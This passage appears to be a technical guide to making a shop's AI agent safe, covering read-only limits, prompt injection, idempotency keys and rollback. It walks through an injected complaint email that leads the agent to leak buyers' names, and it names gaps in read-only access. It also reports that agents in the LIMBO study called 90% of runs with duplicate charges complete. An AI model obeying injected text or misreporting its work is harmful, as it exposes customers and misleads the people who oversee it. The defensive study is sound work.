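| Database account that may only read | The database | A stored function runs with someone else's permissions |
| Replica, a copy that follows the main database | The copy | A function on the copy connects to another database |
| Read-only file mount | The operating system | The same files are open to changes by another path |
| Proxy that passes only safe methods | The proxy | A website deletes something in response to a GET |
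| Separate read-only password or key | The service that issued it | The agent finds a more powerful one |

Stored functions are the least obvious of these gaps. In the PostgreSQL database, a developer can create a function that runs with its owner's permissions, and by default every account may call a new function. If the shop's purge_old_orders function works that way, an agent whose account has only read permission could still use it to delete old orders. The developer can prevent this by removing the default permission and granting it only to the accounts that need it.

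Putting the connection in read-only mode is a weaker protection, because a SQL command can switch the mode off. A rule that approves only certain commands is also hard to test fully. Waghmare and Sufi ran three approved queries on a test PostgreSQL database and found its rows unchanged, but they caution that this doesn't show every command of that kind is safe.

A replica rejects changes to its own data even when a function attempts them. It also keeps the agent's overnight searches from slowing the main database. But its data is usually slightly out of date, so an agent that checks it just after a customer pays might conclude that the payment failed and charge the card again.

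The shop can mount a folder as read-only, so that the agent's programs can open the files in it but not change them. This doesn't restrict commands sent through sockets, which are special files that programs use to communicate. If the folder contains the socket of a program that manages the server, the agent may be able to make changes by sending commands to that program.

Filtering by method is difficult in practice because most web traffic is encrypted. A proxy normally handles encrypted traffic by opening a tunnel and, in Fielding's description, forwarding the data blindly in both directions. To tell a GET from a DELETE, it has to decrypt the traffic. It will then also block harmless reads that use POST, and every MCP tool call made over the web uses POST. The filter is more useful for a service whose owner has confirmed that its GET requests only read data.

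A separate key limits the agent only if the agent can't get another one. Configuration files often contain passwords, so an agent that can read the site's files may also be able to change its database. The shop should keep passwords out of every folder the agent can read. It should also test each limit by attempting a harmless write with the agent's own account, since a wrong setting may go unnoticed until the agent tries to change something.

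### How a read can do harm

Even perfectly enforced read-only access can burden the server. Fielding's definition of a safe method covers only "reasonable use", which a program can easily exceed. One commenter on Jason Fried's post warned that prefetching could overload sites that had followed every rule, because each visitor would request many more pages. An agent that repeats a slow search of all orders could also slow the shop's checkout, so the shop needs to limit the number of reads and how much computation each one uses.

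Disclosure is harder to control, because the server that answers a web search can keep any customer data the request contains. Moving the data from the URL into the content of a QUERY or POST request keeps it out of many logs, but the server still receives it.

A request can disclose information even when it contains no customer data. Levine and Herkula mention that a sender can link to an image in an email and check whether the recipient's software fetches it. If it does, the sender learns that the address is in use.

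What the agent reads can also change what it does next. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in a web page, review or email that the agent is likely to read. For example, an attacker might email the shop a complaint containing instructions to look up recent orders and then open an address on the attacker's website that includes the buyers' names. The attacker would get the names even though the agent had only read an email, some orders and a web page.

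### Limiting combinations

None of those three reads is dangerous alone. The attack needs text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to send the data out, so a designer can block it by removing any one of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for as long as nobody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

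- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

The shop's agent has all three as soon as it reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and replies. Taking away its write tools wouldn't be enough, because a web search also communicates externally. The shop could instead split the work between one session that searches the web for lamp parts without access to orders and another that handles orders without access to the web. The second session still needs supervision if it reads and answers customers' messages. The split fails if the first session passes text from a web page to the second, since the text may contain an attacker's instructions.

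The rule addresses prompt injection and is not a general test of safety. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every combination of two properties "Safe". But an agent that can change the shop's database and never sees an outsider's text satisfies the rule, and it can still delete the orders table by mistake. Evoke Security (2025), a critic of the rule, quotes Meta's own warning that it "should not be viewed as a finish line for mitigating risk".

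### Tracking what a session has read

A host application can also apply this kind of limit while the agent works. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that records whether a session has read any data. Once a session has done so, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible and asks for approval, unless the owner has approved all the call's destinations in advance.

They tested it on recordings of 2,158 earlier runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from τ²-bench and AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing prompt injection. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted attack, which succeeded in 47. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those successes to a particular call, and counted how many of these calls each policy would have held for approval. They also counted the approval requests in the 1,209 harmless runs.

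| Policy | Attack calls held, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat every web visit as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks than the plain read/write rule and asked only nine more questions, an increase of about 0.5%. It caught all 11 because it counted a web read as a possible disclosure. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same number as the plain rule.

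The last row of the table suggests that tracking the session added little here. Asking about every web visit, whatever the agent had read before, caught the same 29 attacks with only seven more questions in the harmless runs. A designer who can't build a session guard could therefore get most of its benefit from the simpler rule, at least if the agent visits the web as rarely as it did in these recordings. The shop's agent searches for parts all day, so there the guard could avoid many more questions.

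Both policies would interrupt people often. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without an interruption under the guard, and 118 under the read/write rule. The guard had no approved destinations in this test, so a shop that listed its usual parts suppliers would be interrupted less. The shop would have to choose which sites to approve carefully, because an approved site can still receive customers' data in a web address.

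The result of 29 out of 29 is also less decisive than it looks. It excludes the 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't link to a particular call, and it comes from a single, fairly old model. Also, nobody answered the requests for approval. A busy employee might have approved some of the attacks, and an agent might have tried another route after a refusal.

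## Making writes safe to repeat

Most of the shop's work needs writes. The agent has to charge cards, create orders and send email over a network that sometimes loses messages. When no answer comes back, the agent must decide whether to send the request again. If it retries a charge that already went through, the customer pays twice, but giving up on one that failed leaves the order unpaid.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

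A timeout shows only that the host application stopped waiting. The request may have been lost before it reached the service, or the service may have made the charge and the reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout either way. The request may also still be in transit or queued at the service, and take effect after the agent has moved on.

Suppose the agent charges a customer in France €40 for a lamp, and the first request gets stuck in a queue.

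| Seconds | What happens | Paid, without a key | Paid, with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent sends the charge | €0 | €0 |
| 30 | The host application stops waiting | €0 | €0 |
| 32 | The agent looks for the charge and finds none | €0 | €0 |
| 35 | The agent sends the charge again, and it succeeds | €40 | €40 |
| 90 | The first request leaves the queue | €80 | €40 |

The agent was careful here. It checked before it retried, and the check was accurate, since at 32 seconds there was no charge.

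An idempotency key prevents the second payment. The host application generates a random identifier before the first attempt and sends it with both attempts. At 35 seconds the service makes the charge and records the identifier. When the older request arrives at 90 seconds, the service finds its identifier and returns the earlier result without charging the card again.

### How a service handles a key

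Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how most of Stripe's services handle repeated requests. Once a request with a new key starts to run, Stripe saves the response and returns it for any repeat with that key. Stripe also compares the parameters, so if the agent reuses the key but changes €40 to €45, it gets an error. If Stripe rejects a request before running it, for an invalid parameter, for example, it saves nothing, and the shop can fix the request and send it again.

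The saved response can be an error. When a request returns error 500, a general server failure, the charge may have gone through anyway. Repeating the request with the same key returns the same error, even if Stripe has since worked out what happened. Repeating it with a new key could charge the customer twice. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the developer should look up the charge and check Stripe's notifications about it. If Stripe answers that a request with the same key is still running, the shop should wait and try that key again.

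Keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. A shop that still doesn't know the outcome after a day shouldn't retry with either the old key or a new one. The window varies a lot between services. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives 30 minutes, so if an agent waited until morning to retry the night's failed requests, their keys would have expired.

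According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, Stripe's newer interface recognises repeats for 30 days. If the first attempt failed or only partly succeeded, a repeat makes Stripe retry the unfinished work instead of returning the old error.

A service has to record a request's key and carry out the write together. If it charged a customer and then crashed before recording the key, a repeated request would charge the customer again. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), a design for agents' database writes, puts both steps in one transaction, a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. If a second copy of the request arrives while the first is still running, it has to wait. It then gets the first copy's receipt if the first succeeded, or can run itself if the first failed, since the failed copy's record of the key is removed. Putting both steps in one transaction is harder for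 a payment service, because the bank's part of the work happens outside the service's database.

The web does not yet have a finished standard for keys. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards, has a working draft by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, dated October 22. The draft has the caller send the key in a header called Idempotency-Key and requires the service to publish its rules, including when keys expire. The service should return different errors for a missing required key, a key reused with different content, and a repeat request sent while the first is still running. Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay already use a header of this name, while PayPal and Square have their own versions.

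The question of what a repeated request should return after a failure is still open in the draft. In the previous version, Jena and Dalal (2025) had the service return the original result, "success or an error", much as Stripe's older interface does. Under the October draft, the service should return a response consistent with completing the request as the user intended, which is closer to Stripe's newer interface. The working group hasn't settled on this wording.

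The draft also warns that without prior knowledge "a general client cannot assume the server will respect this request". *UndoBench* (2026) tested how agents recover from failures. One method attached a key to every write, but only three of the tested endpoints used the keys to remove duplicates. The shop's inventory should therefore record which services honour keys, and for how long.

### Writes that need no key

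Writes that set a value, such as a new price, are already idempotent and need no key. Many databases also offer an "upsert", which updates the row with a given order number if it exists and inserts it otherwise, so a repeat doesn't create a second row. Designers who have a choice should give the agent tools that write in these ways.

Making such a write conditional on the record's version tag can stop a late copy from overwriting somebody else's change. But a service that doesn't issue tags for a record may ignore the condition, as Strauss pointed out on the HTTP standards mailing list, or it may refuse the request. If the agent's retry fails because the tag has changed, the agent has to read the record to find out whether its own first attempt or a colleague changed it. A version tag also doesn't help with a new charge, which has no earlier version.

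The remaining option is to ask the service what happened to the request. This is easier if the request carried an identifier, which is why Stripe recommends storing the shop's own reference with each new object. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, distinguish an accurate answer from a final one. A service can correctly report that there is no charge while an earlier request is still pending. The answer may also be out of date because, by default, lists in Stripe's newer interface can lag behind recent changes. A report of no charge justifies a retry only if the service also guarantees that the first request can no longer take effect.

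### Why checking cannot be enough

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can replace that guarantee. Li compares two situations after a write without a key times out, one in which the request is lost and never runs, and another in which it runs δ seconds after the timeout.

Suppose the agent's procedure depends only on what it observes and always completes the task within T seconds when the request is lost. In that situation, only resending the write can complete the task, so the agent must resend within T seconds. Now suppose the same agent is in the second situation, with δ greater than T + λ, where λ is the delay before a new charge shows up in a lookup. Until the agent resends, every check gives the same answer as in the first situation, so it resends here too. Then the original request also runs, and the customer pays twice.

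A smarter model has the same limit, because the argument covers every procedure based on observation. An agent that must never charge twice has to leave some charges unmade, or hand them to a person, even though resending them would have been safe.

A known limit on how long a request can stay in flight would solve this problem. If the payment service guaranteed that every request takes effect within two minutes or never, the agent could wait two minutes, plus any lag in the lookup, then check whether the payment went through and safely resend the request if it hadn't. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The agent would also need to know whether the limit applies to its retries, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a separate guarantee.

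Li's second result gives conditions under which keys are sufficient. The service must carry out the request for each key at most once, return the original outcome for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent then resends the request with the same key until the service confirms the write. This ensures that the write takes effect at least once, and the shared key prevents any other copy, including one still in flight, from repeating it.

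Real services only partly meet these conditions. The argument depends on the key not expiring while the agent is still retrying. Stripe's older interface also saves a 500 error and returns it each time the request is repeated, so an agent that kept resending until it got a confirmation might never stop. The key would still prevent a second charge, but someone would have to check whether the first had gone through.

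### How often agents duplicate writes

Li also built LIMBO, a simulation of six services an agent might use: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks resemble ordinary office work, such as billing three customers for an invoice, then notifying the finance team. In each episode, the simulator can attach a fault to one write, so every model encounters the same fault at the same point.

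| Fault | What the agent sees | What happened to the write | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | It never ran | Check, then resend |
| Lost reply | Timeout | It took effect | Check, then move on |
| Late request (two versions) | Timeout | It takes effect 90 seconds after sending, or 40 seconds to two hours after | Resend with the same key |
| Server error (two versions) | Error 500 | It took effect, or it never ran | Check first |
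| Interrupted batch | Timeout | The first half took effect | Check, then send the missing half |
| Double delivery | Success | It took effect twice | Only a key on the first attempt helps |
| Clear refusal (four versions) | A specific error | It never ran | Follow the error message |

The simulator keeps a ledger of every effect, and Li used it to grade the agents. The ledger shows duplicates that are not visible in the final state. If an agent charged a customer twice and then refunded one charge, the ledger still showed two charges, and Li counted a duplicate.

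The study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models. Of the eleven kinds of write that aren't idempotent, only charging cards and posting on the social network Mastodon accepted a key. Each task ended with a request that every action happen exactly once. The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate when the agents had no extra safeguards. "Check works" combines lost replies, interrupted batches and server errors where the write had still taken effect.

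| Model | Check works | Late request (90 seconds) | Double delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li counts the first six as frontier models. After a lost reply, they duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before resending. Checking failed when the request was still in flight, and they duplicated the write in 56% of episodes. With double delivery, the duplication rate was 74%, and it was almost the same for every model but the oldest. In that case the agent gets an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to investigate.

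In late-request episodes, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lookups with a documented lag and waited for the length of that lag, but the original request hadn't run yet.

Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes when they had no way to look them up, compared with 28% when they had an up-to-date lookup and 31% when the lookup lagged. Without a lookup, they usually asked the simulated on-call operator, who could see what had really happened, whereas with one they trusted the result. The operator always answered truthfully and within 15 simulated minutes, which the shop can't count on at night.

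The agents' reports rarely revealed the problem. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The shop therefore can't find double charges by reading the agent's summaries, and has to compare its orders with the payment service's records.

The instruction to do everything exactly once also reduced duplicates. Without it, they rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. The instruction had no clear effect on double deliveries, but adding it to the shop's instructions takes only one sentence.

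Li then changed the services so that every write that wasn't already idempotent accepted a key, and ran four of the models again. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall. The agents' only instruction to use the keys was a description in each tool, yet they attached one in 98% of the episodes with a fault. The last column shows the results with a guard, which is software between the agent and the services that attaches keys automatically and checks before it lets a retry through.

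| Fault | Few writes accept keys | Every write accepts keys | Every write accepts keys, with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error, write took effect | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Interrupted batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Late request (90 seconds) | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Double delivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The choice of host application hardly mattered. Li ran one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three commercial host applications and a minimal one. In all four, the model duplicated 35% to 37% of writes when few services accepted keys, and none when all did. For a shop, these results favour a better payment interface over a better model, at least for faults that checking can't resolve.

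### Waiting compared with keys

Since a known time limit makes checking safe, Li tested how well waiting works. Software between the agent and the services held back each retry until a set time after the original request, allowed for any lag in the lookup, and then checked whether the original had taken effect. The original always took effect after 90 seconds in one version of the test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. Success meant completing the task with no duplicate, and times were simulated.

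| Approach | Success, 90-second delay | Success, variable delay | Average time, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
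| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

A two-minute wait did slightly better than keys when the delay was short and predictable, but when the delay varied, even an hour's wait did worse than keys and took far longer. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, and waiting would do better with a service whose requests were never delayed by more than a few minutes. The shop would need the service's operator to promise that limit, because it can't learn the longest possible delay from the delays it has seen so far.

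### How keys still fail

Keys did worse than a two-minute wait in the first test because agents didn't always use them properly. Li examined 490 retries of late requests to services that accepted keys. In 432 of them, the agent reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In 56, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries caused duplicates. Adding a key to the retry doesn't help in that case, because the service can't connect the retry with the earlier request. In the other two, the agent created a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

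These are mistakes in tracking keys, a job the host application can take over from the model. It can generate the key before the first attempt, save it where it will survive a restart, and use the saved key in place of any key the model supplies on a retry.

The software must decide what counts as the same action. If it derives the key only from the content of the request, a customer who buys the same €40 lamp twice in one day pays for only one. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, derive the key from the agent, the action, the content and a block of time. That allows a repeat purchase later, but if the software recalculates the key for each attempt, a retry that falls in the next block would get a different key. For the shop, a key based on the order number and the step, such as "charge for order 5012", avoids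 both problems. The key should be unique to the shop's account, since Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses a key might retrieve another customer's saved response.

A model may also pick the wrong key when it sees more than one. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, told models that a software tool had timed out and a lookup had found nothing. They gave the original key, explained that repeating the request with it was safe, and asked for a single decision. Some prompts also mentioned a second key that offered no protection. When the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40.

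Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly every time. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so Luna might do better in ordinary use. Still, the problem is easy to fix. If the host application supplies the key, the model doesn't have to choose one and can't be misled by a stray key in an old log.

Liu and colleagues judge a retry by what the agent knew at the time. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the earlier attempt has not taken effect and will not do so later. LIMBO's ledger instead records what happened, so a blind retry counts as a success if by luck it causes no duplicate. A shop that reviews its agent's logs should look for those lucky retries too, because the same decision will sometimes cause a double charge.

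The two studies' results for the same model can differ widely. In a supporting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions, but in LIMBO it duplicated 65% of late requests. The tasks and settings differed, and so did the number of chances to resend. LIMBO allowed up to 40 tool calls, and an agent that holds back at first may still resend a few steps later.

### What the host application can add

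Mansoor and colleagues tested a software wrapper that goes around each tool, attaches keys, and checks whether a write took effect before retrying it. They ran 300 simulated episodes with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% when the agent activated a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% when it recorded an invoice.

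The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the researchers told the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li tested a similar wrapper, without the keys, on agents that were free to check. This wrapper made almost no difference to the stronger models and raised the success rate of the weakest of the four models from 59% to 62%.

In a separate run, Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The simpler version did at least as well. It produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper, and succeeded in about 80%, compared with 72%. The samples were small, but the result fits Li's proof, since an agent that never resends can't duplicate a late request.

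Some host applications retry automatically, which makes duplicates more likely. Many programming libraries resend failed requests without notifying the program that uses them, so the model has no chance to check first. When Li added automatic retries like these, success without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. Stripe's libraries can also retry automatically, but they can attach a key when they do. The shop should switch off automatic retries for any write that has no key or other protection against repeats.

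A safeguard can also make the model less careful. Li's guard sent the model a message saying that it would check before any identical retry. With that assurance, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of late-request episodes instead of 12%. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard couldn't detect requests in flight either. Li suggests that such software should attach keys silently, or report that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

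### What a key cannot prevent

A key lets the service recognize repeats of one decision, but it doesn't show whether the decision was right. If the agent misreads an email and concludes that a customer wants a second lamp, it will create a second order and charge for it under a new key. The service will correctly treat this as a new purchase.

A key also doesn't help when the amount is wrong. Suppose the agent charges €400 for the €40 lamp. The key ensures that the customer pays the €400 only once, even if the request arrives several times. If the agent then sends the right amount with the same key, it gets an error because the content has changed. If it uses a new key, the customer pays €440 in total. The shop has to refund the first charge, and the refund is another write that can time out.

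## Restoring an earlier state

If the agent's mistake is in the shop's own database or files, the shop can often put back what was there before. The methods differ in how much of the old state they record, how long the record lasts, and what happens to work other people have done since.

### Database transactions

The quickest way to undo a database change is to cancel it before it becomes permanent. Aalto University's course page *Transactions and multi step operations* explains that the BEGIN command opens a transaction, COMMIT makes all its changes permanent at once, and ROLLBACK discards them.

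Suppose the agent has to raise the price of 300 lamps by 10% in a shop with 4,000 products. It opens a transaction, runs the update and counts the changed rows. If the count is 4,000, the update has changed every product, and the agent can roll back before customers see the new prices. It can also set a savepoint, a marker inside the transaction, and later discard only the changes made after it.

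The database records each change in a log before altering its main files. After a crash, it uses the log to recover committed transactions and discards unfinished ones. An administrator who keeps the log can also combine it with an older backup to rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment, such as a minute before a bad command.

ROLLBACK works only until the commit, which can happen automatically. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a statement sent without BEGIN is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds. Some client libraries also send BEGIN and COMMIT automatically. Waghmare and Sufi tested an existing SQLite tool that committed updates before replying, so a later ROLLBACK had no transaction to cancel. The shop's SQL tool should therefore accept a group of commands in one call, along with a check to run before committing, such as a limit on the number of changed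 rows.

The agent can't keep a transaction open overnight for the manager to review the prices in the morning, because other users couldn't change those rows while it is open. To undo a change after the commit, the shop needs a saved copy of the old values. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a row's old values in the same transaction that changes them, so a change can't commit unless the old values are saved too.

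### Snapshots, version control and backups

The shop can save copies in several ways, and will probably need more than one.

| Method | What it restores | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Uncommitted changes in one database | The commit |
| Saved row values | The rows the agent changed | Someone changes the same rows, or the shop deletes the saved values |
| File snapshot | The files it covers | The host application deletes the snapshot |
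| Sandbox snapshot | Files and running programs in an isolated environment | The host application deletes the snapshot |
| Version control | Any committed version of a file | Someone removes that version from the history |
| Delayed deletion | A deleted record or file | The date set for final deletion |
| Backup | The whole database or disk, as of the backup | The shop deletes that backup |

A snapshot may cover less than its user assumes. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. It keeps snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Rewinding undoes edits made with the agent's own editing tools. It doesn't undo changes made by shell commands, the text commands that run programs on a computer, or most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code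 starts. If the shop's agent deleted a folder of product photos with a shell command, rewinding would not bring it back.

Running programs also hold state in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, addresses a flaw in programming agents that reset files with the version control program Git. The files return to their earlier state, but programs still running in the sandbox keep the later state in memory. For the same reason, restoring the shop's price file may not correct its website until someone restarts the web server.

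A sandbox snapshot doesn't cover outside services. If the agent updates the shop's database and writes a report in its sandbox, restoring the sandbox removes the report but doesn't undo the database updates. Guo and colleagues' system records a compensating action for each supported remote change and runs those actions during a rollback. It saves only the parts of files and memory that have changed. Agents using it took 1% to 3% longer on system and database administration tasks.

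Version control keeps a history of files, and Anthropic recommends using it alongside checkpoints. But Git only has the versions that someone committed, and an agent with enough access can rewrite the history. In one benchmark task, an agent has to purge leaked passwords from a repository where some colleagues' unfinished work exists only in commits that no branch leads to. If the agent purges old commits before putting that work back on a branch, the work is lost. The shop should keep a second copy of its repository on a server where the agent can't rewrite history.

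With delayed deletion, the agent's delete tool only marks an order as deleted, and a separate program removes it after, say, 30 days. The agent must have no other way to delete orders and no control over that program. Delayed deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites an order instead of deleting it.

Backups can restore the most, but restoring one can also erase newer data. If the shop backs up its database at 2 a.m. and the agent empties a table at 5 p.m., restoring the backup over the live database loses 15 hours of orders. It's usually better to restore the backup as a separate database and copy only the missing rows into the live one. A replica can't replace a backup because it normally copies the deletion within seconds. The shop should keep backups in an account that the agent's passwords can't open, because in real accidents, agents have destroyed backups along with the data.

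### Preserving later work

Restoring an old copy can also erase changes that someone else has made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and tried to remove only the agent's changes. They tested each method on four small files with different characters and line endings, and the results were the same for all four files.

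| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | No change made | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit lost | No change made | No change made |

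Where the table says "no change made", the software left the file as it was for a person to sort out. That takes someone's time but loses nothing, so it is a better default than restoring the whole file. A merge saves that time when the edits are in separate paragraphs, but someone should still read the result, because the colleague's paragraph might refer to something the agent added.

Undoing a commit in Git can also fail to restore the earlier state. The documented method is a "soft reset" to the previous commit. In ordinary cases this restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. When the agent had committed during a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. The next commit would then be an ordinary one, which wouldn't record that the branches had been combined.

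If a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A guard that checked for the latest commit deferred the undo in this case. A similar guard protected the SQLite table. Without the guard, removing the table had also deleted a colleague's new row.

For changes to existing rows, Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values and reversed the agent's update only if the row still held the values the agent had written. This worked even when someone had since edited a different row. If the same row had changed again, the reversal matched nothing and the newer value stayed. The shop could likewise restore an old price only where the current price is still the one the agent set.

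These tests made one change at a time, so they don't show what happens if a colleague saves a file while the restore is running.

The method of recovery can matter as much as the action. Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, under somewhat different test conditions. None of the three browsers recovered text from an editor with formatting, where the shop's staff would probably write product descriptions.

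### STRATUS

Some agent systems undo their own failed attempts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. Two of the agents, which detect and diagnose faults, can only read. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses the ones that don't work. Each attempt at a repair goes as follows:

1. The mitigation agent records the system's current state and how severe the fault is.
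2. It runs up to 20 commands. For each change, the system adds the affected component and its earlier state to a stack, a list that it will read from the newest entry back.
3. The mitigation agent measures the severity again, and keeps the changes if the fault is no worse than before.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent works back through the stack and restores each component.
5. The mitigation agent can then try another plan, with up to nine retries.

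The severity score is a weighted sum of the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines, and is infinite if the whole system is down. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty upgrade raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. STRATUS also rejects any command that it can't undo, or changes it into one that can be undone. For instance, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

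Chen and colleagues prove that between attempts the severity never exceeds its starting level, because reading changes nothing, a successful attempt leaves the severity the same or lower, and undoing a failed one returns the system to its previous state. The proof assumes that the undo is exact and that no other agent makes changes at the same time. They acknowledge that exact undo is hard for some application data and for interactions with outside systems. The lock that keeps other agents out also wouldn't stop one of the shop's engineers from changing the same service.

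The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt, when the shop's customers would experience the state that scored 30. The score doesn't count lost data either, so an attempt that cleared an alert by emptying a table could pass the test. Refusing destructive commands therefore matters as much as the undo agent.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to test how much the undo contributes on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures.

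| Version | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retry from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless the system first undid the failed attempt, because each failure tended to make the next repair harder. The sample of 13 problems is small, but the difference is large. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. In eight ITBench problems, though, it relied on restarting programs, which cleared the simulated fault but wouldn't fix a lasting one. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) finds that evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

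### AgentRewind

STRATUS restores the system that its agents are repairing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also restores the agent's context, which is the instructions, messages and tool results that the model works from. It is for long tasks in which an early mistake spoils the later steps.

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the context and of the workspace, the folder in which the agent works. It keeps the file copies in a Git repository outside that folder.
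2. If the agent decides it is stuck, it asks for a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. It chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The system restores the files and the context to that checkpoint. It reads the earlier tool results from a log and doesn't run those tools again.
5. It adds the note to the context, and the agent continues from there.

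In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and produce a catalogue of image files without altering six deliberately broken ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. Without rewinding, the agent made new broken files to replace them, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started over after each failure recovered the files but lost its repairs to the library, and failed on all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the step just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and finished the task.

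Zhuang and colleagues compared these strategies on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start over, with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
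| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

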